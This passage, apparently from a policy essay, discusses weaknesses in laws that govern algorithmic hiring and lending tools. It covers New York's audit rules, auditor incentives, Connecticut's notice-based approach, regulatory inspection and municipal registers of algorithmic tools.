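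Employers in New York can escape the law by changing how they describe their own decisions, and most of those that responded to Wright and colleagues said it did not apply to them. The researchers would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer describes its use. The EU AI Act comes closer to this because it covers recruitment tools based on their purpose.

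An auditor who depends on clients for work has a reason to please them. New York's rules also let auditors decide how to examine a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. Lenders had no independent auditor, which suggests that who runs a test may matter less than whether someone with power reads the result.

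**Action on bad results.** New York doesn't require employers to fix a bad ratio, and publishing one exposes them to legal risk, so they have good reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues see the lack of a "safe harbor" for employers that publish honestly as part of the problem. They also suggest setting a minimum ratio. A minimum would be easy to enforce, but employers might choose data that got them just over it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes Connecticut's law as partly derived from New York's, but with notices to applicants in place of audits. This spares employers the risk of publishing a bad result, but applicants will learn even less about how a tool treats different groups.

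Having to justify a gap at least made someone at the lender look for an alternative, but executives could still reject it as too expensive. Regulators' examinations of lenders were also confidential. That may have made lenders more candid, but it kept researchers and borrowers from learning what the tests found.

Regular inspection has the strongest support in the interviews, but Black and colleagues find that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost entirely omit it. Inspection needs trained staff and a government that wants them to look, and the bureau's memo shows how quickly that political support can disappear. A private right to sue is harder for a new administration to remove, so inspection works better as an addition to lawsuits than as a replacement.

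Public registers have a similar weakness if nobody checks the entries, as with Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. In August 2026 the state comptroller found that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest list documented a record number of tools, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports. A longer list can help a journalist or claimant discover that a system exists, but it may still be incomplete, and the tools on it may be untested.
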